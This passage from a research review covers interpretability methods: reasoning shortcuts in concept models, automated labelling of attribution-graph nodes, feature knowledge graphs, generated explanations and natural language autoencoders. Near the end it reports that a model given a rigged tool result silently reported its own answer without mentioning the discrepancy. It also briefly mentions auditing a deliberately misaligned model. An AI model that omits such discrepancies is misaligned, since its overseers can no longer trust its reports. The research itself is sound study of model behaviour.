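Marconato and colleagues write that learning sums and products together leaves only the correct reading of the digits. That is wrong for these two examples. A model that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, because their order doesn't affect either result.

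### Remedies for shortcuts

Concept labels are the most direct remedy for shortcuts. According to the review, they prevented all shortcuts in benchmarks based on arithmetic and on simple scenes of shapes, but not in BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam pictures. Labels are expensive, and in the worst case they have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible detector can learn the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. A cheaper option is to label a few typical examples of each concept and make the model compare new inputs with them. This method succeeded and failed on the same benchmarks as concept labels.

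Training on several tasks at once worked on digit arithmetic, but the review lists no tests of it on the other benchmarks. The table of readings shows that the benefit depends heavily on which tasks a designer combines. Software can estimate the number of shortcuts before training, but finding a natural second task that removes them all may be difficult.

Uncertainty estimates can alert users to shortcuts without removing them. A method called bears trains several concept detectors to produce correct answers and encourages them to disagree about the concepts. In the car example, one detector might read pedestrians as red lights while another reads them correctly. Their average score for "pedestrian" would be 0.5, a sign that the concept is unreliable, while they would agree on "green light". Ordinary models of this kind tend to be confident even when their concepts are wrong. Marconato and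 colleagues report that bears identified unreliable concepts better than standard ways of estimating uncertainty, and that five to ten detectors were enough. A newer method, NeSyDM, needs only one model and did at least as well. Detectors may still agree on a wrong concept if they have all learned the same shortcut.

These estimates are probably most useful for deciding what to label. In experiments the review describes, asking people to label the most uncertain concepts reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than standard methods of choosing examples. Another option is to rename the concepts after training, but this works only if the model has swapped them one for one. For example, renaming can't separate red lights from pedestrians if the model uses "red light" for both.

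Building a link into a model therefore guarantees that the model uses the link, but not that the linked concepts mean what their names suggest. This limits even formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a system has some property. They might prove that a car always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is true. If the detectors for pedestrians and red lights have swapped meanings, the proof is still valid, but it shows that the car stops for red lights instead. To discover the swap, the engineers would have to test the concept on pictures of pedestrians and red lights, just as researchers test whether a unit's name fits in an ordinary network.

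## Naming the nodes and links of a language model's graph automatically

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concept names before training, but the nodes in an attribution graph of an ordinary language model start without names. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reports that a typical graph for one short prompt has 600 to 5,000 nodes. Naming the important nodes and grouping them into supernodes by hand can take one to two hours per graph, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

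Several systems now use other language models to name the nodes and links. This saves a great deal of time, but the naming model can use its general knowledge of the world to produce a name that sounds right for reasons unrelated to the network under study.

### Grouping units by what drives them and what they affect

Arora and colleagues automate the whole procedure in ADAG, which uses the model's own MLP units as nodes. They tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers usually name a unit from the texts that activate it most and the output words it directly promotes. Arora and colleagues object that this ignores influence from or on distant tokens. They found that the eight preceding tokens explained a unit's activation well only in the first three layers.

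ADAG instead gives each unit a profile for every prompt, made of two lists:

input attribution of token i = x_i × gradient of the unit's activation with respect to x_i

output contribution to word j = unit's activation × gradient of word j's score with respect to that activation

Here x_i is the list of numbers that represents token i. To compare two units on a prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists, I, and of their output lists, O. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. ADAG replaces negative values with zero and combines the two:

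similarity = 2 × I × O / (I + O)

Suppose two units both respond to "Dallas", so that I is 0.9. If O is 0.3, their similarity is 0.45. If one unit raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, O might be −0.3, and their similarity would then be 0. An ordinary average of I and O would be 0.3 in this second case, which might put the two units in one group, where their effects would partly cancel.

ADAG averages these similarities over the prompts where both units appear, then divides the units into a number of groups that the researchers choose. For 64 groups on questions about capitals, the results were:

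| Method | Unevenness of group sizes | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| ADAG with an ordinary average | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| K-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward's method | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Standard spectral clustering | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when units resemble their own group much more than the nearest other group. ADAG clearly beat the three standard algorithms at the bottom of the table, but its score of 0.19 is still low, so many units could probably belong to a neighbouring group instead. Another variant reached 0.27 but had less even groups and 5.2% opposing pairs. The supernodes in the finished graph therefore depend partly on the researchers' choices.

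### Scoring a description by what it predicts

ADAG describes the inputs and outputs of each group separately. For inputs, an explainer model receives the prompts with the most important tokens marked and proposes a description. A simulator model then uses the description and the unmarked prompts to predict a value for each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, which depends on their pattern and not their size. If the true values for three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and the simulator predicts 0, 0 and 1, the correlation is 1. The procedure for outputs is similar, but the models work with possible next words.

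To compare automatic descriptions with human ones, the researchers used eight groups that people had already assembled for the Dallas prompt. An expert and the explainer received the same examples, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions:

| Group | Inputs, automatic | Inputs, human | Outputs, automatic | Outputs, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
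| State | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| Say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

On average, the automatic and expert descriptions were equally good for inputs, and the automatic ones were much better for outputs. But the comparison favours the automatic descriptions, because each was chosen as the best of 20 attempts using the same score. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote the automatic descriptions and simulated them, so it may do better with its own phrasing than with an expert's.

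Arora and colleagues then ran the full system and ablated its groups one at a time. The model normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These effects fit the labels well. But most groups had little effect on the top answers when ablated alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether their labels are right.

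A second task used variants of a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful medical advice. Changing the activity of individual groups made such advice much more or much less common. This is good evidence that those groups affect the advice, but weaker evidence that their labels are accurate. For example, one influential group had the label "urgent medication reminders", yet Arora and colleagues concluded that it seemed to help the model follow instructions in general.

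### Asking a language model to sort the features

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method on Gemma 2. They gave GPT-5 mini five example texts for each transcoder feature, along with the output words the feature most promotes and suppresses, and asked for a description. The same model then sorted the descriptions into supernodes. It formed groups from the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and then merged or dropped groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

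They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model received a supernode's description and had to identify which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to that supernode. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human supernodes and 80.8% for automatic ones of roughly similar size. In the other test, it had to pick from ten texts the five that activate the supernode's features. It scored 81.8% for human supernodes and 81.7% for automatic ones.

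The second result is more informative. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions, so a test that matches feature descriptions to groups suits those groups. People may have grouped features by their role in the graph, even where the descriptions differed.

The researchers also wrote 100 two-step questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The system produced a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Of the other three, it missed two that were present in the graph, and in the third the pruned graph had no such features. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, and it can presumably identify Dallas as a city in Texas, so it could have produced the name "Texas" without much help from the features. Steering gives independent evidence for the intermediate step, because suppressing its supernode lowered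 the probability of the correct answer and doubling the supernode's activity raised it. A further check would be whether the annotator still reports an intermediate step for questions that the model answers from memory.

The method ignores the layer and position of each feature and the links between them. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues therefore present it as a way to generate hypotheses. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a model select ten, and judged two of these interesting. One snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued it with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests Gemma was already planning to name a river.

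### Testing features on varied prompts

Birardi's method, probe prompting, relies less on a language model's judgement. The model proposes concepts and writes four or five variants of the original prompt. The software records where each feature is most active in each variant, then fixed rules assign a role. In simplified form:

| Role | Rule | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Specific word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of variants | That word |
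| "Say X" | Peaks mainly on words such as "is", from layer 7 onwards | The nearby content word it seems to promote |
| Relationship | Activity spreads over much of the sentence | "(word) related" |
| General concept | Most other features | The content word with the strongest peak |

These rules are easy to inspect and change, but they label a feature a "relationship" based on its pattern of activity. A feature that responds weakly to every word about geography would get this label, even if it had no role in connecting a state to its capital.

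The first version, from November 2025, compared these groups with groups formed by cosine similarity. Features in Birardi's groups peaked on the same word more consistently (0.425 against 0.183), but this is partly because the rules use those peaks to form the groups. A 2026 revision with Gonçalo Paulo added interventions. In one, the researchers suppressed the supernodes for Indiana and its capital and activated those for Minnesota. The model's answer to a question about the state containing Fort Wayne then changed from "Indianapolis" to the start of "Saint Paul".

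Across four subject areas, supernodes chosen by label redirected answers more often than either the most influential features or random sets with the same number of features in each layer. Most swaps worked for states and books, but the success rate was lower in the other two areas. In three of the four areas, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A test that only switches a supernode off can therefore mislead, because the intervention may suppress the correct answer merely by damaging the computation. A change to the specific answer the label predicts is much harder to produce by accident.

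### Similar names for features with different effects

*Circuits Updates* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features in a Claude model that activate on the word "green" and promote words related to green. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature's strongest links led to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

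Goel and colleagues then collected ten sets of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature in each set affected a particular answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates, with a score of 0 for always putting the right one first. Random ranking would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
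| Example texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, the model did little better than chance. The researchers chose these sets because the features looked alike, so labels would normally be more useful than this result suggests. Ten sets are also too few for a precise estimate. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes ranking features for selected prompts from a benchmark of how well people can predict interventions. Still, the green example shows that a feature's links can help determine its name, so naming every node before looking at the links may discard useful evidence.

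In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each sparse autoencoder feature two names, one for what activates it and one for what it promotes. They tested the first name on new prompts, including near misses that should leave the feature inactive, and the second by intervening on the feature. Of 215 features for which both names were good, 70.7% had names that differed in meaning. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", and nobody could explain the connection.

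This matters for graphs because a link leaving the tourism feature depends on what the feature promotes, while the feature's usual name describes what activates it. Liu and colleagues also have a language model write a sentence connecting the two meanings, then use another model call to rate the sentence from 1 to 5. On a sample of 40 features, two researchers agreed with the rater's pass-or-fail decisions 95.0% and 92.5% of the time. Interventions support the output name, but the support for the connecting sentence is a judgement that it makes sense of the evidence.

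Comparing features can also reveal faults that are missed when each feature is named separately. *DECODE* (2026) describes a feature that is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature can be described accurately on its own, but dividing the words this way makes little sense as a distinction between concepts.

### Naming a feature from its direction

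Collecting example texts also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to be run over a large body of text for every new dictionary. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a language model to name a feature from its decoder direction, the list of numbers the feature writes back into the network. They add the direction to the model's activations while it processes a fixed request for an explanation, and train only the layers after that point to produce the answer.

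The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 features with explanations from Neuronpedia, a public database. On features it had not seen, its explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time in one test set, and 80.5% and 56.1% of the time in two sets with stricter quality requirements. Without the training, agreement was at most 2.5%. The model had therefore learned to extract meaning from the directions, though smaller models and later layers gave much lower scores.

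Matching the reference explanation does not establish that a name is correct, because language models wrote those explanations from example texts. A name can also differ from the reference without being wrong. For example, one feature always peaks on the word "forever". The trained model named it "forever", which seems more accurate than Neuronpedia's description, "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Meng and colleagues warn that their model may have learned mistakes from the explanations it was trained on.

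### A knowledge graph built from a model's features

The links in an attribution graph have only weights, even if its nodes are named perfectly. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) adds a written relation to each link. Its graph gets its nodes and links from a model's activity, unlike the knowledge graphs used in methods such as that of the bicycle study.

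The researchers ran a biology textbook through Gemma 2 and recorded sparse autoencoder features at two neighbouring layers, each with a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Many active features represented punctuation or general textbook language. To remove these, they compared the features' activity on the biology book with their activity on a history book and a geology book. They shortlisted up to 30,000 features that were common in the biology book, more typical of it than of the others, or concentrated in particular chapters. A language model then checked whether each feature's concept was visible in the example sentences, belonged to biology, and fitted those sentences better than the comparison ones.

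The first graph links features in the same layer that occur in the same sentences. A feature counts as present if its strongest activation in the sentence exceeds its own threshold. The weight of a link is the Jaccard index:

J = sentences with both features / sentences with at least one of them

If "lung" is present in 40 sentences, "oxygen" in 60 and both in 20, the weight is 20/80, or 0.25. If a feature for "cell" is present in 1,000 sentences, including all 40 with "lung", the weight of its link to "lung" is only 40/1,000, or 0.04. The formula therefore stops very common features from dominating the graph.

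The second graph links features in the earlier layer to features in the later one, using a transcoder with about 16,000 features of its own. For one token and one transcoder feature, the evidence for a link is

E = source present × read × t × write × target present

The two "present" terms are each 1 or 0, and t is the transcoder feature's activation. "Read" measures how well the source's direction matches what the transcoder feature responds to, and "write" measures how strongly the feature's output supports the target. With invented values of 0.5 for "read", 2 for t and 0.4 for "write", E is 0.4 if both the source and target are present and 0 otherwise. The link's weight is the sum of E over all tokens in the sentence and all transcoder features.

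This is better evidence of influence than joint activity alone, since the two features must also be connected by a route through the transcoder. But it doesn't establish that the source activated the target. A transformer layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and the information that activates the target may already have been in that list. The formula also leaves out inhibition because it sets negative "read" and "write" values to zero. Winnicki and colleagues describe the links as an explanation of how one concept "appears to lead to another", not as the model's unique causal structure. They suggest adding attribution-based weights in future work.

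### Recovering the textbook's chapters

The main evaluation tested whether the first graph reflected the organisation of the book. Features from chapters on topics such as inheritance and the respiratory system formed distinct regions. When the researchers counted features that occurred together in the same sentence, 87.0% of the total link weight joined features most associated with the same chapter. The share fell to 81.1% when they counted by paragraph and to 23.0% when they counted by chapter.

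Chapter labels influenced which features entered the graph, though they did not determine the layout or the links. The shortlist favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, and the language model that checked them was given the chapter titles. If a filter kept only features that each occur in a single chapter, two features could share a sentence only if they belonged to the same chapter, so the figure would be 100% however the model organised biology. The real filter was less strict, but the paper acknowledges that the test isn't fully independent of it.

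The book itself could also explain the result. A graph linking the book's words whenever they appear in the same sentence would probably recover many of the chapters without a neural network. Comparing this graph with the model's would show how much the model's features add. An untrained copy of the model, like the one Horta used for image classifiers, would be another useful control.

### Writing a relation on each link

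A language model labels links in the first graph using sentences in which both features are present and others in which only one is. It checks that the sentences support both concepts, then proposes a short phrase to connect them. A validation step rejects phrases that are too general, give the relation in the wrong direction or merely repeat the feature names. If the evidence is weak, the system uses a more cautious relation instead.

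The sentences with only one feature help correct misleading names. One link joined "yellow" to "national parks". The sentences containing both were mostly about Yellowstone, so the link concerned part of a place name, not the colour. A system that used only the two names might have wrongly described the link as being about yellow landscapes.

For the second graph, the language model receives the sentences with the strongest evidence for the link, along with sentences where only the source or only the target is present. It also receives the name of the transcoder feature that contributes most, as a hint. The phrase it writes must describe the link in the direction from source to target.

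The paper shows examples of the finished labels but gives no score for their accuracy. The appendix on labelling gives numerical results only for the recovery of chapters. The paper reports no human ratings of the phrases and no interventions on the labelled links. Winnicki and colleagues hope that such graphs may eventually represent a model's reasoning more faithfully than the explanations it writes, but they explicitly do not claim to have shown this.

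### Relations in the text and in the network

Textbook sentences often state relations, which makes it easy to write a convincing label. For a hypothetical link from "hemoglobin" to "oxygen", the example sentences would probably explain that hemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, so a language model would label the link "carries". It would write the same label if Gemma had learned only that the two terms often occur together. Choosing sentences by the strength of the link doesn't remove this problem, because the label still comes from what those sentences say.

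One test of the labelling is to give the language model sentences for pairs of concepts that often occur together but have no link in the second graph. If the resulting phrases are as specific and convincing as those on real links, the phrases probably describe the textbook rather than the network's computation. Another test could use the record of which transcoder features contribute to each link. If links labelled "carries" share no more of these features than other links do, the label may group similar sentences without identifying a shared computation. This result would be suggestive at most, because a network could compute the same relation in several ways.

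Interventions on paired sentences would be more decisive. Researchers could suppress the hemoglobin feature on the last word of "Hemoglobin in the blood carries" and of "Hemoglobin in the blood contains", then measure the change in the oxygen feature. A large fall after "carries" and little change after "contains" would support the label. Similar falls in both would suggest a general association, and no fall in either would cast doubt on the link itself. Suppressing random features of similar strength would provide a baseline.

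The simulator from ADAG could score the phrase on a link. It would receive only that phrase and predict how strongly suppressing the source feature would affect the target feature in new sentences. If the phrase describes the mechanism, these predictions should be better than those made from the two feature names alone or from another link's phrase.

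## Turning the graph into sentences that people can use

A graph of several hundred nodes is little help to a doctor who wants to know why a classifier reported pneumonia, even if every link is labeled with an accurate phrase. A person or a program still has to turn the relevant part of the graph into sentences. This step can introduce errors, since everyday wording such as "because" or "led to" often implies more than the links support.

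Himmelhuber (2024), in *Combining Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Methods for explaining Graph Neural Networks*, compared more than twenty earlier methods on whether their explanations are faithful to the network and whether they are in ordinary language. Most methods that highlight part of the input graph are faithful but produce no text. Most symbolic methods produce text but are not faithful, because they don't consider the network itself.

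### Choosing, ordering and wording the links

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "harbour". The following graph, including its numbers, is invented:

| Link | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mast, part of, boat | Outside knowledge | An entry in a common-sense database |
| Gull – boat | Joint activity | Correlation of 0.7 across the test photographs |
| Water → harbour | Measured influence | Ablating "water" lowers the harbour score from 4.0 to 2.0 |
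| Mast → harbour | Measured influence | Ablating "mast" lowers the harbour score from 4.0 to 2.5 |
| Sand → harbour | Measured influence | Ablating "sand" raises the harbour score from 4.0 to 4.2 |
| Mast and water → harbour | Learned rule | The network answered "harbour" on all 200 test photographs where both were active |

The writer first chooses the links that are relevant to the reader's question. For "Why did the network answer 'harbour'?", these are mainly the links from "water" and "mast". The writer can leave out "sand" because its effect is small, and should also leave out the two links that end at "boat", since nothing in the graph connects "boat" to the answer.

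The next step is to order the links by the size of their effects or along the path from input to output. The order of sentences can imply a cause even when no verb does. Someone who reads "The network detected gulls. It answered 'harbour'" will probably take the first sentence as the reason for the second.

The writer then needs a verb for each link. The origin of the link limits the choice:

| Origin | Wording it permits | Wording that needs more evidence |
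|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | "A mast is part of a boat" | "The network recognised the mast as part of a boat" |
| Joint activity | "'Gull' tends to appear with 'boat'" | "'Gull' helped the network detect a boat" |
| Measured influence | "'Mast' raised the harbour score on this photograph" | "Masts raise the harbour score" |
| Learned rule | "Whenever 'mast' and 'water' were both active in the tests, the network answered 'harbour'" | "The network checks for a mast and water" |
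| The model's design | "The model computed its answer from its 'mast' and 'water' scores" | "The model based its answer on the mast and the water" |

The last row applies only to models built to reason through concepts. Its two sentences look almost the same, but the second assumes that the "mast" score measures masts. A reasoning shortcut could make that assumption false.

After writing the text, the system can check it by turning each sentence back into a link. Both concepts should be in the graph, the link's direction should match the graph's, and the verb should be no stronger than the table permits. This check can catch an invented concept or an exaggerated verb, but not an error in the graph itself.

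The word "because" causes the most trouble. In the sentence "The network answered 'harbour' because it found a boat with a mast and gulls around it," every object is a node in the graph, but the evidence about boats and gulls consists of a database entry and a correlation, neither of which shows that they affected the answer. Horta and Mileo's sentences about misclassified birds have the same weakness.

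### The same graph in three kinds of text

A template is a sentence with gaps for the concepts and numbers. Applied to the two chosen links, it might give:

"Water" raised the harbour score by 2.0. "Mast" raised the harbour score by 1.5.

A program that applies the learned rule can print its own justification, as NeSyFOLD's does:

"Harbour" holds because "mast" holds and "water" holds.

This "because" is correct for the program, but the sentence gives the reader no hint that the classifier may work differently.

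A language model that received the whole graph and a request for a clear explanation might write:

The network recognised a harbour because it saw a tall-masted boat moored in calm water, with gulls circling nearby.

This sentence is the easiest of the three to read and the least accurate. Nothing in the graph supports "tall", "moored", "calm" or "circling". The boat and the gulls are in the graph, but no link connects them to the answer. The language model has described a typical harbour. The photograph may well look like that, so a reader who checks the sentence against it may find nothing wrong.

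| Method | Control | Fluency | Added claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The designer fixes the verb for each kind of link | Stiff, and repetitive for larger graphs | Any overstatement in the template recurs in every text |
| Printed rule | The text follows the program's steps | Clear for short rules, hard to follow with nested exceptions | None about the program, but readers may apply it to the original network |
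| Free writing | Instructions and checks, with no guarantee | High | Objects, details and causes drawn from general knowledge |

A reasonable compromise is to use a template to determine the claims and a language model only to improve the style. The language model would then receive two plain sentences about water and masts, with no mention of the gulls. It could still add "calm", so the final check is still needed.

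### Why this and not that

People often want to know why a network gave one answer instead of another. The links that answer "Why harbour?" may be the wrong ones for "Why harbour and not beach?". Continuing the invented example, the writer needs the effect of each ablation on both scores:

| Ablated concept | Harbour score | Beach score | Harbour's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
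| Water | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Mast | 2.5 | 2.8 | −0.3 |
| Sand | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The contribution of a concept to the contrast is

contribution = harbour's lead with the concept − harbour's lead without it

Subtracting a concept's effect on the beach score from its effect on the harbour score gives 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1 for "water" and 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 for "mast". "Water" raises the harbour score as much as "mast" does, but it raises the beach score by about the same amount, so it doesn't explain the choice. Ablating "mast" changes the answer. The graph therefore supports the sentence "The network answered 'harbour' and not 'beach' because 'mast' was active; without it, 'beach' would have scored higher."

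An experiment supports the "because" here, but only for this photograph and this kind of ablation. Each alternative to "harbour" also needs its own calculation, since "mast" would probably do little to explain why the network classified the photograph as "harbour" rather than "marina".

### Guiding the text with influential words

Some systems build the graph into the model that writes the explanation. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents G-TEx, which works with language models that give an answer and an explanation together. The nodes of its graph are words from the input rather than learned concepts. Its tasks include e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and ComVE, where the model identifies which of two statements contradicts common sense.

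Yuan and colleagues first train a model to give only the answer, then use its attention weights to find the most influential words. They link these words in one of three ways: every chosen word to every other, pairs of words from the two parts of the input, or pairs of longer phrases. The links have no stated relation, and all start with equal weight. An extra layer inside the writing model then updates each word's list of numbers, h, from its neighbours:

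new h = σ(W × [h, average h of the linked words])

W contains learned weights, σ is a nonlinear function, and the brackets join two lists. The researchers train this model to produce both the answer and the explanation.

To test the explanations, they inserted random adjectives into the input, which might turn "a man on a horse" into "a man on a wooden horse". If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention "wooden". If it doesn't, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. The table compares ordinary training with G-TEx, using phrase links for e-SNLI and word links for ComVE. The last column, the share of inputs whose answer changed, follows from dividing the third column by the second:

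| Model and task | Unfaithful when the answer changed | Unfaithful among all inputs | Inputs whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 47.7% → 33.3% | 17.7% → 10.1% | 37% → 30% |
| BART, e-SNLI | 57.7% → 45.2% | 22.5% → 14.6% | 39% → 32% |
| T5, ComVE | 92.4% → 90.5% | 69.0% → 57.5% | 75% → 63% |
| BART, ComVE | 91.1% → 87.9% | 70.5% → 58.3% | 77% → 66% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 12.18% is the percentage-point drop in the third column for BART on ComVE. About ten of those points come from the answers changing less often. The added stability is welcome, but the explanations are not much more faithful, since 88% of cases where an inserted word changed the answer still failed the test. The e-SNLI results are better evidence for the method because the explanations there mentioned the inserted word more often.

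The choice of links also matters. On ComVE, linking pairs of words from the two parts of the input raised T5's overall rate from 69.0% to 76.9%. Yuan and colleagues point out that the first part of every ComVE input is the same question, so links to it probably help little.

It is less clear how much the graph contributes. In a simpler comparison, the researchers appended the influential words to the input as a list. For BART on ComVE, this gave an overall rate of 68.8%, compared with 58.3% for G-TEx. But neither the list method nor ordinary training includes the extra layer, so some of the gain may come from the layer rather than the links it uses. The influential words also come from the first model, while the explanation accompanies the answer of the second, which may rely on different words.

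Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a version of the paper under the same title at the EMNLP conference. It extends the experiments to decoder-only models, the design used in most current chatbots, and reports the same maximum gain.

### Explaining a graph network through a language model

*From Nodes to Narratives* (Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) presents LOGIC, a method for explaining graph neural networks that classify items with text attached, such as research papers linked by citations. LOGIC gives a language model access to the graph network's internal values. Earlier systems asked a language model to describe the output of an existing explanation method. Baghershahi and colleagues object that this passes on the method's mistakes and ignores the network's own representations.

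LOGIC therefore trains a projector, a small network that converts the graph network's representation of a paper into a few artificial tokens for the language model. Training minimises

loss = β × text loss + (1 − β) × similarity loss

The text loss is low when the tokens resemble the language model's own representation of the paper's text. The similarity loss is low when papers that the graph network represents similarly remain similar after conversion. The designer sets β between 0 and 1.

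The language model then receives the tokens for the paper in question and for the papers that could have influenced its classification. It writes an explanation and decides whether each of the other papers supports the classification. Papers it doesn't mention count as neutral. The prompt includes an instruction to refer only to the listed papers, and a filter removes any that the model invents. This filter is a simple check of the text against the graph, but it covers only the nodes.

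To evaluate the explanation, the researchers keep the supporting papers, discard the opposing ones, and run the graph network again on the remaining papers. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the classification stays the same. They also add randomly chosen neutral papers until the selection reaches a fixed fraction of the original. For example, if that fraction is half of 20 papers and the language model names six as supporting, four of the ten selected papers are random. Some of the fidelity could come from papers not mentioned in the explanation.

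Baghershahi and colleagues report a good balance between fidelity and size on four datasets, and better scores for qualities such as insightfulness. But fidelity measures how well the papers were selected, not whether the sentences about them are accurate. The text loss pushes the tokens towards each paper's subject, so the language model could write "this paper supports the label because both are about genetics" from the subjects alone. Removing that paper and measuring how the graph network's score changes would test the claim directly.

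### What readers can do with the text

Yuan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations, and found that G-TEx reduced redundant content and improved overall quality. Another measure compares the explanations with ones people wrote for the same inputs. With phrase links, T5's similarity score on e-SNLI rose from 15.4 to 16.3. The ratings and the similarity score both measure plausibility. If a model reaches its answers in an unusual way, a faithful explanation should differ from a human one, so greater similarity could mean the explanation is less faithful.

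A better test of usefulness is to have readers predict what the network will do. In the harbour example, they could read one of the texts, see the same photograph with the mast covered, and guess the network's new answer. Readers of the contrastive sentence should guess "beach", while readers of the fluent sentence may think the boat and the gulls are enough and guess "harbour". Comparing these guesses with the network's real answer then shows which text was more useful. A third group should see the original answer but neither text, because people can often guess from the picture alone.

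Researchers can use the same experiment to find out how many concepts readers can handle, by giving different groups explanations with two, five, ten or twenty links and seeing when readers' predictions stop improving. A longer explanation may be more complete but leave readers worse at predicting the network.

Trust needs a separate measurement for right and wrong answers. Suppose people review 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and decide whether to accept each one. With invented results:

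| What reviewers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| The answer and a text | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |

The text improves the total by two decisions, but reviewers now accept 80% of the wrong answers instead of 50%. If a study reported only the total, the text would look like a success. The text could be a serious failure in medicine, where accepting a wrong diagnosis can be much worse than questioning a right one.

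### Translating activations directly into text

Another approach translates a network's activations directly into text, without a graph. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, using pairs of activations and known answers. The training is therefore limited to cases where researchers know what the activations contain.

Natural language autoencoders avoid that restriction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* page explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers treat a description as good if it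 leads to an accurate reconstruction. The score is

variance explained = 1 − reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the score is 0.7. The published autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score stayed almost as high when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, so the two copies do not seem to rely on a hidden code.

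Editing the text provides causal evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, changed related words too, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

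In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This is the more convincing result because the edit itself didn't mention odd numbers.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, they may refer to a particular king when the input only discusses the king's dynasty. Claims were true more often when they were about general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several nearby tokens. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims, and it made the writing worse.

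The reconstruction score has a further problem with relations, because it depends on how well the text identifies one activation and doesn't test how the model arrived at that activation or what it did next. "The model is thinking of a rabbit because of the carrot" could score as well as "The model is thinking of a rabbit and a carrot", even though no measured link supports the "because".

Text descriptions can give researchers a hypothesis about a model with little effort, and researchers can then test it with a graph. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. An attribution graph confirmed this, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one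 for numbers ending in 92.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help AI agents, rather than people, find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

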